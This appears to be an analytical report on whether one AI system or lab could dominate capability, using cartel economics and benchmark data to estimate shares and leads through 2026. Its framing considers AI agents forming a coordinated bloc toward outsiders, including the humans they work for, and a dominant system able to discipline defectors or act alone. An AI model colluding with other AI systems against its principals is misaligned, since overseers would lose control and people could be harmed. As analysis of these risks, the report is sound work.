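# Will one AI system hold a dominant share of capability?

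## What a dominant member is, and why it matters for groups of AI systems

A dominant member of a group has a share so large that its choices alone largely settle the outcome for the rest. The idea comes from the economics of cartels, where a group with one very large producer behaves differently from a group of near equals. The same distinction may matter for AI. A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, which increasingly work as agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks on their own. Several of these systems might one day form a bloc, a group that coordinates its conduct toward outsiders, including the humans its members work for. A bloc's cohesion, meaning how well it holds together when some members would gain by leaving or cheating, probably depends on how capability is spread among its members.

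The main question is whether capability will become concentrated enough for one AI system to be dominant. A further question is how either outcome would affect a bloc of AI agents. There is little record so far of AI agents forming lasting blocs, so much of the thinking about cohesion has to start from groups of firms and governments.

### Cartels and the temptation to cheat

A cartel is a group of producers who agree to limit output so that the price rises and they all earn more. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) names three problems that every cartel faces from the start. Its members must agree on who produces how much, keep one another from cheating, and keep outsiders from entering the market.

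In an exercise from the textbook chapter *Price Leadership*, three firms sell the same good, and each unit costs $30 to make. The price in dollars is 120 minus the total number of units sold. The firms form a cartel that allots 15 units to each, so the price is $75 and each firm earns 15 × $45 = $675. If one firm secretly makes 20 units, the price falls to $70. That firm earns 20 × $40 = $800, and the other two earn $600 each. If all three make 20 units, the price falls to $60 and each earns $600, less than under the cartel agreement.

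Each firm earns more by cheating, whatever the others do. If one firm cheats, an honest firm earns $600 but could earn $700 by cheating too. If two cheat, the last honest firm earns $525 but could earn $600.

Cartels that survive do so mostly because the same producers meet repeatedly. In the example, a cheater gains $125 once. If the others respond by overproducing too, the cheater then earns $75 less in every later round than the deal would have paid, so two rounds of retaliation more than cancel the gain. A patient firm that expects to be caught will therefore keep to the deal. Levenstein and Suslow surveyed many empirical studies and put the median life of a cartel at five to six years, though many collapse within a year and some last for decades. The samples are not random, since prosecutors in effect chose some of them. Cheating was also a less common cause of collapse than one might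 expect, and new entrants and disputes over how to divide the gains did more damage.

### When one member is far larger than the rest

A small producer that cheats barely moves the price, so it gets nearly the full benefit of its extra sales. A very large producer that expands lowers the price of everything it sells, so it has its own reason to hold back. It may also have enough idle capacity to flood the market and punish a defector. Economists call a large member a swing producer if it raises or cuts its output to keep the price where the group wants it.

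The fringe consists of the smaller producers around the dominant member, each too small to settle the outcome alone. They sell as much as they like at a price that others keep high by limiting their own output. In a model of firms with identical costs, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) proved in *On the stability of collusive price leadership* that firms outside the cartel always earn more than firms inside it. Levenstein and Suslow note that a large member can also be hard to discipline when all the others are small.

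De Beers, a South African diamond company, shows both the strength and the limits of a dominant member. It bought rough diamonds from mines around the world and resold them through its own marketing arm, which in its early days handled over 80 per cent of world trade. The Northern Miner's *The Power of Peddling* recounts that Zaire, with less than 3 per cent of world production, tried to sell on its own in 1981. De Beers released similar stones from its stockpile, the price fell, and Zaire came back on worse terms. According to Kretschmer's *De Beers and Beyond* (1998), the Soviet Union accounted for 20 to 30 per cent of production, and when its stones flooded the Antwerp market in 1984, De Beers could not afford a fight and won the Soviet Union back with better terms. Infoplease's *The Diamond Cartel* records that in 2000 De Beers announced the end of its policy of controlling supply.

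Saudi Arabia has played a similar part in OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, but with a smaller share and less control. In the early 1980s it cut its own output to offset overproduction by other members. Gately (1986), in *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse*, calculated that by 1985 it was producing more than 60 per cent less than in 1979. No other member cut as deeply except Iran and Iraq, which were at war and which Gately treats as special cases. Then Saudi Arabia and some of its neighbours decided to win back their share of the market, and the price of crude fell by more than half in the first half of 1986. OPEC's revenue dropped sharply, but Saudi revenue fell only slightly because the extra barrels almost made up for the lower price. A member that can start a price war and lose little revenue can credibly threaten the others.

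The threat does not always work. Saudi Arabia pumps about a third of OPEC's oil (9.19 million of 27.16 million barrels a day in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OPEC Crude Output Climbed to 27.16 Million Bpd in October* (2026)), but the United Arab Emirates still left the group on 1 May 2026, as DW reported. Before the war with Iran, the UAE had been pumping about 3 million barrels a day with capacity for about 4.8 million, according to Axios' *UAE leaves OPEC to pursue "accelerated" production* (2026), so staying meant leaving a lot of oil unsold. Some analysts doubt that OPEC was ever much of a cartel. Kemp and Van Doren (2023), in *Misperceptions of OPEC Capability and Behavior*, point to members who cheat on their quotas without punishment and call it "more a political club." If they are right, a third of the output is too little to make members keep their agreements, and De Beers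 in its early decades is the better example of dominance.

### The objects in the AI case

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. In this report, a lab is a company that trains and owns such models and decides who may use them and on what terms, such as OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini) or Anthropic (Claude). The public frontier includes only released models, and a lab may have a stronger one that it has not released.

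A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. A lab can load that file onto many computers and run many copies at once, each on a different task. Unlike a barrel of oil, which goes to one buyer, one model can work for millions of people at the same time, so a system's influence depends on how many copies run as well as how good each copy is. The copies also come from the same training and may tend to act alike. A thousand copies could count as one member of a bloc or as a thousand members, depending on how a member is defined.

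Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Any single benchmark covers a narrow range of skills, so some organisations combine many of them into an index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. An index shows which model is ahead and by how many points, but not how much that lead matters in practice. A model ten points ahead might be slightly more useful than its rival, or it might be able to do things the rival cannot.

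Compute, the computing power that labs use to research, train and run AI systems, is the closest thing in AI to an oil field. Chips are expensive and someone has to own them, and a lab with more of them can try more experiments and run more copies of its systems.

Two other features of AI tend to spread capability more evenly. The first is open-weight release, in which a developer publishes a model's parameters so that anyone can download and run it. The developer cannot withdraw the model afterwards, whereas an oil producer can close a well. The second is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Distillation lets a follower gain some of the leader's ability without repeating all of the leader's research. Oil has no equivalent, because buying another producer's oil does not teach the buyer how to find more.

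### Three ways capability could be spread

A dominant member would be a single system with far more capability than the others, such as one lab's model that, counting all its copies, did two-thirds of the world's AI work and did the hardest parts better than any other system. A bloc of AI systems that included it could threaten defectors as De Beers threatened Zaire, and any bloc that formed without it would have little influence. But the other members couldn't hold the dominant system to its promises, and it might not need partners at all. It is therefore unclear whether a dominant system would be better or worse for people outside the bloc, because the bloc would depend on that system's conduct and the system might be able to do serious harm alone.

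Capability could instead be split almost equally among a few labs, say four with about a quarter each. This is close to the three-firm exercise. No member could punish another at little loss to itself, so each would have to trust the rest or watch them. But with few members, agreement is easier to reach and cheating is easier to notice, and Levenstein and Suslow conclude that this kind of concentration generally helps collusion.

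In the remaining structure, a few labs have the best models, and behind them is a large fringe of weaker open-weight models that anyone can run. OPEC faced a similar fringe. After the price rises of the 1970s, production grew in Mexico, the North Sea and many smaller places, and Gately reports that demand for OPEC's oil fell by nearly 40 per cent between 1979 and 1982. An AI bloc among the leaders could lose its hold in the same way, even with perfect discipline, if users had good enough models on their own machines. A model that is a year behind will be good enough for some tasks but not for others, perhaps the dangerous ones. The developers of the weaker models might also not want to join the bloc. Bos and Harrington, in *Endogenous cartel formation with heterogeneous firms*, found that when firms differ in capacity, stable cartels can form among the largest while sufficiently small firms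 stay out and undercut them.

These structures can overlap. De Beers, for example, was a dominant firm with a fringe of smaller competitors. The spread of shares can also change within a few years, as it did in diamonds, or faster.

### Who expects what

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the leading AI project could well gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to take control of the world and stop rivals from challenging it. If AI comes to do most of the work of improving itself, progress may become so fast that a head start of a few months grows into a gap nobody can close, which would be far greater dominance than any seen in diamonds or oil.

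The economist Robin Hanson expected many comparable systems instead. He debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who defended the sudden leap by one project, over many essays and then live in 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson's reason is that innovation consists mostly of many small improvements and occasional bigger ones, so a single insight is unlikely to carry one project far ahead of everyone else. In the same conversation, he put human-level AI at least a century away, which now looks much too long. His argument about small steps doesn't depend on that date, though, and the record of which projects led, and by how much, is a fair test of it.

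Many investors in 2026 are betting on several winners. OpenAI looked unstoppable until autumn 2025, then Google's models pulled ahead, then Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue from business customers, and in spring OpenAI responded with GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*. One person who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that a single dominant lab would be the bigger worry, partly because government customers need to shop around on price and compliance. But buyers can keep several suppliers in business even when one has by far the best model. Frequent changes of leader are also weak evidence of how large each lead is. A system that was far ahead in March and behind by June could still have held a bloc together in March, though its partners would have had little reason to fear it for long.

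## Deciding what to count and turning a lead into a share

Whether one AI system was far ahead in March depends on what counts as one system and how the lead is measured. A system could be a single running copy of a model, all copies of that model, all the AI one lab runs, or all the AI in one country. The same facts can show one dominant system or none, depending on which definition is used.

### Copies, models, labs and countries

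Suppose AI systems around the world do 100 units of work a day. Lab A, an American company, does 40 of them, 25 with a large model and 15 with a smaller one. Lab B, also American, does 15 with one model and 10 with another. Lab C in the United States and Lab D in China each do 10 with a single model. The last 15 units come from an open-weight model that a Chinese developer published and that hundreds of companies run on their own machines.

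The largest share is 25 per cent if we count each model separately, which few people would call dominant. It is 40 per cent if we group models by lab, and 75 per cent if we group them by country, which is nearly the share De Beers had in its early days. Each share is negligible if we count every copy separately. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist if they ran on cheap models, so one agent's share would be about one part in two billion.

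The right unit is probably whatever can act as one. A lab can retrain, restrict or shut down every copy it runs, so it is the natural unit if the worry is what a company might do with its systems. A country is the right unit only if its government can direct all the labs on its territory. American labs compete for the same customers, so no single decision-maker controls the 75 per cent in the example. Copies of an open-weight model also lack a single decision-maker, because hundreds of separate owners run them.

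If the worry is that AI agents will coordinate for their own ends, perhaps against the company that made them, common training may matter more than common ownership. If the three firms in the cartel exercise were copies of one model and always chose alike, each would earn $675 if they all kept the deal and $600 if they all broke it, so none would gain by cheating. Real copies work for different people, with different instructions and information, so they will not always choose alike. Counting all copies of a model as one member therefore overstates their unity, while counting each copy separately probably understates it.

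The choice also changes comparisons between real systems. The July 2026 essay *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* puts the best American models ahead of the best Chinese ones, but on one popular index Google, an American lab, was already behind its Chinese rivals. A system can also be dominant in one kind of work but not in another. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found OpenAI's model ahead in mathematics and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ahead in software.

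### Why a score is not a share

Dividing a model's index score by the sum of the models' scores does not give its share of capability, because the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. If one model scores 368 and its rival scores 337, the calculation gives them 52 and 48 per cent. Subtracting 300 from both scores would not change the ranking or the 31-point gap, but the calculation would then give 65 and 35 per cent.

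The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an example of how such numbers are made. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group fits a statistical model to many benchmark results, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Another pair of numbers would have worked as well. Epoch AI describes an ECI value on its own as an abstract number.

A gap in points can be converted into a gap in expected scores on a particular test. Epoch gives each benchmark a difficulty, on the same scale as the models' capability, and a slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. The expected score is 1 / (1 + 2.718^(−x)), where x is slope × (capability − difficulty). A model whose capability equals the difficulty should therefore score 50 per cent.

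Epoch compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 points should go from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI, a gain more than twice as large. On a test that is far too easy for a model at either level, the same ten points add almost nothing to its score.

Two models with equal scores can also differ greatly in how much work they do for the money. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place on its index. Running the tests cost $3.26 per task with Astra and $7.63 with Fable. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by November GPT-6.2 Sol was on a par with GPT-6 Astra at about 15 per cent of the cost per task,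 so a fixed budget would buy six or seven times as many tasks. These figures depend on what the labs charge, which may be far more or less than a task costs them.

A high ECI score doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

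### Looking back and looking forward

Time is a better measure of a lead than points, but there are two ways to count it. The lag is how long ago the frontier had the follower's current score, so it depends on how fast the frontier has moved since then. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the frontier's current score, so it depends on how fast the follower improves.

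A follower's lag and the time it needs to catch up can differ widely for the same pair of models. Suppose the leader has had a model at 150 points since January and releases one at 160 on 1 June. A follower has 150 points that day and gains one point a month. The frontier was at 150 only the day before, so the follower's lag is one day, but it needs ten months to reach 160. If the leader releases nothing more by 1 December, the follower has 156 points and needs only four more months, but its lag has grown to six months because the frontier has been above 156 since 1 June.

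This happens because labs release models in jumps. Fitting smooth trend lines through the releases removes the jumps but can hide a real change of pace.

The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, on 16 July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, its ECI score falls between those of two OpenAI models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier, so it lagged by about five months. The essay measures the forward-looking gap against Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. Moonshot's own trend reaches that model's estimated score in late December 2026, and the trend for all Chinese models reaches it in March 2027. The essay counts from April, which gives gaps of about 8.6 and 11 months. Counting from Kimi-K3's announcement gives roughly five and eight. These forecasts extend straight-line trends, and each has an error range of several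 months.

The choice of index makes an even larger difference. On Artificial Analysis' index, Kimi-K3 was only about 1.5 months behind. According to the essay, this is because the index gives most of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, so it measures everyday usefulness better than general ability.

Even on one index, the lag depends on the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight model trailed the frontier on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. It resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. This generous rule gave an average lag of four months,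 while requiring the open-weight model's main estimate to be higher gave six.

The average gap was 8 points. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points is almost seven months of progress. Epoch warns that it may be underestimating the lag, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading labs do not always release their best models. The later comparison of rivals therefore needs to use the same rule throughout for what to count.

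### From a lag to effective capacity

The falling cost of AI links a lag, which is a length of time, to a share, which is a fraction of the work that all systems can do. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In the study, the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering a PhD-level science question at 75 per cent accuracy cost about 30 cents. Less than 18 months later it cost four hundredths of a cent.

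A 13-fold fall in a year is about a 1.24-fold fall each month. Suppose that a lab L months behind the leader pays today what the leader paid L months ago for the same performance. If the cost falls m-fold a month, the lab pays m^L times as much per task as the leader does. Its compute, C, then does only as much work as a smaller amount of the leader's compute would:

effective capacity = C / m^L

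Each month of lag multiplies the compute needed to match the leader by 1.24, so a four-month lag multiplies it by about 2.35. A follower with 100 units of compute and a four-month lag therefore has the same effective capacity as a leader with about 43. Each lab's share is its effective capacity divided by the sum for all labs. If the leader also has 100 units and there are no other labs, the leader's share is 70 per cent and the follower's is 30.

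More compute can make up for a longer lag, but only up to a point. Suppose a third lab has 200 units, half of all the compute, and is eight months behind. It needs about 5.5 times as much compute per task as the leader, so its effective capacity is about 36 units. The three labs then have 56, 24 and 20 per cent of effective capacity.

The result depends heavily on how fast the cost falls. The table gives the leader's share against a single rival with the same amount of compute.

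| Fall in cost per year | Rival 4 months behind | Rival 6 months behind | Rival 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 59% | 63% | 75% |
| 13-fold | 70% | 78% | 93% |
| 75-fold | 81% | 90% | 99% |

The 13-fold figure is probably too high for this purpose, because part of the fall comes from better hardware, which labs with older methods can also buy. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes in *The Price of Progress*. They found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They then looked only at open-weight models, whose prices competition should keep close to cost, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left about a 3-fold fall a year from better algorithms. The estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* range from about 3- to 4-fold a year, though one of them is for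 the cost of training a model, not running it. At 3-fold a year, a four-month lag makes each task only 1.44 times as expensive.

The 13-fold figure may also be too low for the newest abilities. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a performance level falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when the level is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Gundlach and colleagues found a 31-fold yearly fall for the highest-scoring models on one science test and 1.7-fold for the lowest. A short lag could therefore matter a lot on recently solved tasks and little on older ones. But part of the early drop may come from companies giving up the premium they charge while they have no competitors, which doesn't change how much compute a follower needs.

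The cost does not fall smoothly either. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that the cost of a given result on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, hardly changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. A follower that lags by a few months loses almost nothing during a flat stretch but could be severely handicapped just after a drop.

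The formula also assumes that a lab behind in ability is equally far behind in cost, although a follower might specialise in small, cheap models. For now the assumption looks reasonable. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Tabarrok (2026) argues that open-weight models are less of a threat to the leaders than they seem, because frontier models are also becoming cheaper at any given level of ability. In November, Artificial Analysis found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta made up the entire cost frontier of its index, meaning that no other company's model offered a higher score for the same money.

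### Tasks that only the leader can do

The formula assumes that a lab can make up for weaker work with more compute, which is sometimes true. Suppose the leading model solves half the problems on a test. With ARC-AGI's slope, a model 8 points less capable would solve about 16 per cent. If checking an answer is cheap and every attempt has the same chance of success, the weaker model needs about six tries per success and the leader needs two. The weaker model's owner therefore pays about three times as much, which is close to what the formula gives for a lag of five or six months at a 13-fold yearly fall.

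But repeated attempts often fail for the same reason. A model that lacks a necessary idea may fail on the thousandth try as it did on the first. On such a task, the follower's effective capacity is zero however many chips it has, and the leader's share is 100 per cent until a rival closes the forward-looking gap. A single figure for a lab's share averages these tasks with routine ones, so it can hide the most important part of the lead.

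Analysts often count chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their raw calculating speed, but this is a poor guide to how many agents the chips can run. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Two labs with the same number of H100-equivalents could therefore run quite different numbers of agents. Labs also use some of their chips for research instead of work for outside users.

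### From shares to dominance

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the standard measure of market concentration, is the sum of the squares of each member's percentage share. A monopoly has an index of 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms have 4 × 25² = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal members that would produce the same value. In the example of 100 units of work, the index is 1,600 by model, equivalent to about six equal members. By lab it is about 2,400, equivalent to about four, because the hundreds of companies that run the open-weight model add almost nothing. By country it is 6,250, more concentrated than a market split equally between two members.

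The index is about 2,500 in two of the cases that matter most here: a market of four equal firms, and a market where one firm holds half and hundreds of tiny firms share the rest. Only the firm with half the market could perhaps discipline its rivals cheaply.

Nor does the leader's share alone settle how much power it has, because that also depends on how quickly others can replace it. Economists describe this with the elasticity facing the leader, the percentage of its sales that it loses when it raises its price by 1 per cent:

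elasticity facing the leader = (e + (1 − s) × f) / s

In this formula, s is the leader's share, e is the percentage by which total demand falls when the price rises by 1 per cent, and f is the percentage by which the fringe then expands its output. A low result means the leader can raise its price without losing much business.

If the leader sells 80 units in a market of 100, with e = 1 and f = 5, a 1 per cent price rise makes buyers want one unit less and the fringe expand its 20 units by 5 per cent, or one unit. The leader therefore loses two of its 80 units, or 2.5 per cent. If the leader instead sells only 40 units and the fringe cannot expand, so f = 0, the leader loses only the one unit that buyers no longer want, which is also 2.5 per cent of its sales. The leader with an 80 per cent share has no more power over price than the one with 40 per cent, because its fringe can expand when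 the price rises.

In the other two combinations, the elasticity is 1.25 for a leader with 80 per cent and a fixed fringe, and 10 for a leader with 40 per cent and a responsive fringe. A profit-maximising firm sets its margin, as a fraction of its price, equal to one divided by the elasticity, so the first leader would charge five times its cost and the second about 11 per cent more than its cost.

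For AI, the "price" can stand for any terms that a leading lab or system imposes, such as fees, restrictions or refusals to do some kinds of work. The fringe's response depends on how many spare chips it has and how good its models are. The response is probably small over a few weeks, because demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI. Over a year or two, the fringe can buy more chips and train better models, and the leader loses power unless it has moved ahead again.

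A lab's share and the speed at which rivals could catch up have to be judged together, and separately for different kinds of work. A lab might do 40 per cent of the world's AI work and also be the only one whose models can find a certain kind of software flaw. If its rivals could expand quickly, it would have little power over the terms for routine work. But it would have a monopolist's power over anyone who needed those flaws found, until a rival's models could find them too.

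## Measuring the leading lab's lead over its nearest rivals

A lab's effective capacity depends on how many months it lags the leader, so that lag needs careful measurement. Closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters, are the best place to start because every model to top the ECI since GPT-4 in March 2023 has been closed.

### Who led, and by how much

Epoch AI recalculates the ECI as it adds models and tests, so scores from different months are not reliably comparable. All scores in the table come from a single calculation using data from 1 September 2026. A model took first place if it scored higher than every earlier release. The last column gives its lead over the best model any other lab had released by the day it came out, rather than over the previous leader, which often came from the same lab.

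| Leading model | Lab | Took first place | Days in first place | ECI | Points ahead of the best rival lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 Dec 2024 | 104 | 142.7 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 31 Mar 2025 | 16 | 144.6 | 2.0 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 55 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 Jun 2025 | 58 | 147.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 61 | 150.0 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 Oct 2025 | 42 | 150.3 | 3.4 |
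| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 Nov 2025 | 23 | 153.1 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 56 | 155.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 Feb 2026 | 28 | 156.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 Mar 2026 | 49 | 158.6 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 Apr 2026 | 47 | 161.7 | 5.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 Jun 2026 | at least 65 | 162.5 | 0.8 |

The count for Fable 5 stops at 13 August, when the newest models in the data came out. Epoch AI itself counts 98 days for o1, apparently because it dates the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro a few days earlier.

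GPT-4 held first place for 352 days. Epoch AI counts 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks. Labs tended to lead for longer than individual models did, because the new leader often came from the same lab as the old one. OpenAI had the top model on 500 of the 539 days between the releases of o1 and Fable 5, and Google had it on the other 39.

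A lab's lead is usually largest on the day it releases a model and then shrinks. OpenAI was 7.5 points ahead when it released o1. Five weeks later DeepSeek released R1, which cut the gap to about 3 points, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut it to 0.9 in February 2025. From 17 December 2024 to 13 August 2026, the leading lab was on average 2.7 points ahead of the next one, and it was more than 5 points ahead on only 69 of the 604 days.

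### How firm first place is

Most of these leads are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI gives each score a 90 per cent interval, which is about three points either way for the newest leaders. Only o1, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro had intervals entirely above that of the best rival lab's model on the day they were released. (GPT-5 has no interval because Epoch AI uses its score to set the scale.) If Epoch AI counted only statistically significant changes of leader, several leads would last moderately longer.

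Recalculating the index can also change which model ranks higher. GPT-5.5 Pro still led Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0 when Epoch AI calculated the seven-week median, but by September Fable 5 was ahead by 0.8. In an older Epoch AI calculation, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2, which came out three weeks later. In the September data, GPT-5.2 is ahead by a quarter of a point. Although neither model had changed, the gap between them moved by 2.2 points, nearly as much as the average lead.

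Refusals also complicate the comparison, because Anthropic built safeguards into Fable 5 that block some requests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that testers could pass a blocked task to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, or count it as a failure. Artificial Analysis passed blocked tasks on, and Opus 4.8 handled roughly 8 per cent of the tasks. Fable 5 ranks lower when refusals count as failures. Which method suits a customer depends on whether the customer would set up the same fallback. Neither is a good measure of what Anthropic could do with the model, since the company can presumably turn its own safeguards off.

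A top score is also no use to customers who cannot buy the model. On 16 June, a week after Fable 5 came out, Artificial Analysis noted that the model was "not currently available for use".

### Where the labs stood in late 2026

In late November 2026 the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were tied at about 174 on the ECI, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That is a fast rise from 162.5 in June. Epoch AI's September trend line projected about 168.6 for that week, and both models scored near the top of its 90 per cent range for the next record-holder, 165.0 to 174.7. Progress may have sped up, as the evaluator METR estimates it has at Anthropic, or part of the rise may come from another recalculation of the ECI.

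In the September data, which put the labs on one scale, Anthropic's best model was at 162.5 and OpenAI's at 161.7. Then came Moonshot at 157.3, Google at 157.1, the Chinese company Alibaba at 156.4, SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, at 156.2, and DeepSeek and Meta at 155.2. On this evidence, two labs led the field in summer 2026. Anthropic was 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI, which was 4.4 points ahead of Moonshot, and the six labs behind the leaders were within about two points of one another.

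Artificial Analysis also had Anthropic and OpenAI in front in early September, followed by Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, the Chinese company Z.AI and Google. Epoch's index had Meta eighth rather than third, and Google fourth rather than seventh. Meta ranked higher on Artificial Analysis partly because that index included a newer model, Muse Spark 1.3, while the Epoch data stop at version 1.2. The rest of the difference probably comes from the choice of tests. On version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 53 points each, Claude Opus 5 scored 51, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 and OpenAI's July model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 47.

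In November, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on its index, and OpenAI's new release took second place. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44, though Meta also has a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Google's Gemini 4 Neon improved slightly on Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17 per cent less per task. The two indices agree on which two labs lead, but the labs are level on the ECI, while one is ahead of the other on Artificial Analysis' index.

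Comparing scores across versions of Artificial Analysis' index can be misleading. Fable 5 scored about 65 when it came out in June, and Fable 5.2 scored the same in November. But Fable 5 scored only 50 on version 4.3 in September, so the matching scores don't mean that Anthropic made no progress in those five months. A new version can also open a gap between models that were tied. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on version 4.3, but Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* now lists Astra at 57 and its *Claude Fable 5.1* lists Fable 5.1 at 50. The cost per task is higher for both models than it was in September, so Artificial Analysis has probably moved to a newer and more demanding set of tests.

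### A tie on one test and a wide gap on another

Even within a single version, models that tie on the combined score can differ widely on individual tests. Artificial Analysis reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 59 per cent on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, against 52 per cent for Fable 5.1. But on GDPval-AA, which covers professional tasks from 44 occupations, Astra did worse than OpenAI's previous model. Artificial Analysis observed that Astra took 24 steps per task there, against 60 for Fable 5.1.

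Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in June was just as uneven. Fable 5 was 3.8 points ahead of the standard version of GPT-5.5 on the ECI, but less than a point ahead of the Pro version. On GDPval-AA, where a panel of AI judges compares pieces of work, Fable 5 was rated 1818 and GPT-5.5 was rated 1531. If these ratings follow the usual Elo formula, the judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 84 per cent of the time.

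The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports scores of 88 per cent for Fable 5 and about 75 per cent for GPT-5.5 on the benchmark's hardest tier. That lead is large, but it equals roughly one month of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. Its Opus 4.5, released six and a half months before Fable 5, scored below 10 per cent on the same tier.

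The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients paid for and measures how often judges rate the result at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports scores of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent each for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 met that standard about twice as often as either of the others, which looks like a large lead.

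The lead is much smaller when measured in months. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. The top score has since risen more than 16-fold in about 13 months, doubling roughly every three months. At that rate, a twofold gap is about three months of progress, and GPT-6 Astra was already two months old when Fable 5.2 came out. A fairer comparison would be with GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's November model.

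Which model leads on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, depends on the setup, meaning the software that passes the task to the model, carries out its moves and may help it keep notes. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes results from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

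The useful comparison is between the models when each is in its best setup, because a lab that wanted to use its system for something important would surely build the best software it could around it. The standard result may therefore not be the right one to use. But comparing the 100 with the 79 doesn't show that OpenAI leads either, because Fable 5.2 didn't get a setup of its own. Someone would have to adapt one for it first.

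Some tests are now too easy to measure a lead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

The best scores on newer tests are further from the maximum, but these tests have fewer tasks. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes a set of 60 programming tasks meant to need a senior engineer's judgement. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 50.6 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.6, a difference of about three tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 33.9 per cent. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the joint leaders on Artificial Analysis' index in September, were well behind Sonnet 5.5 with 32.2 and 31.1.

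### Models the labs have not released

All of these scores come from models that outsiders can test. The best-documented private model is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public.

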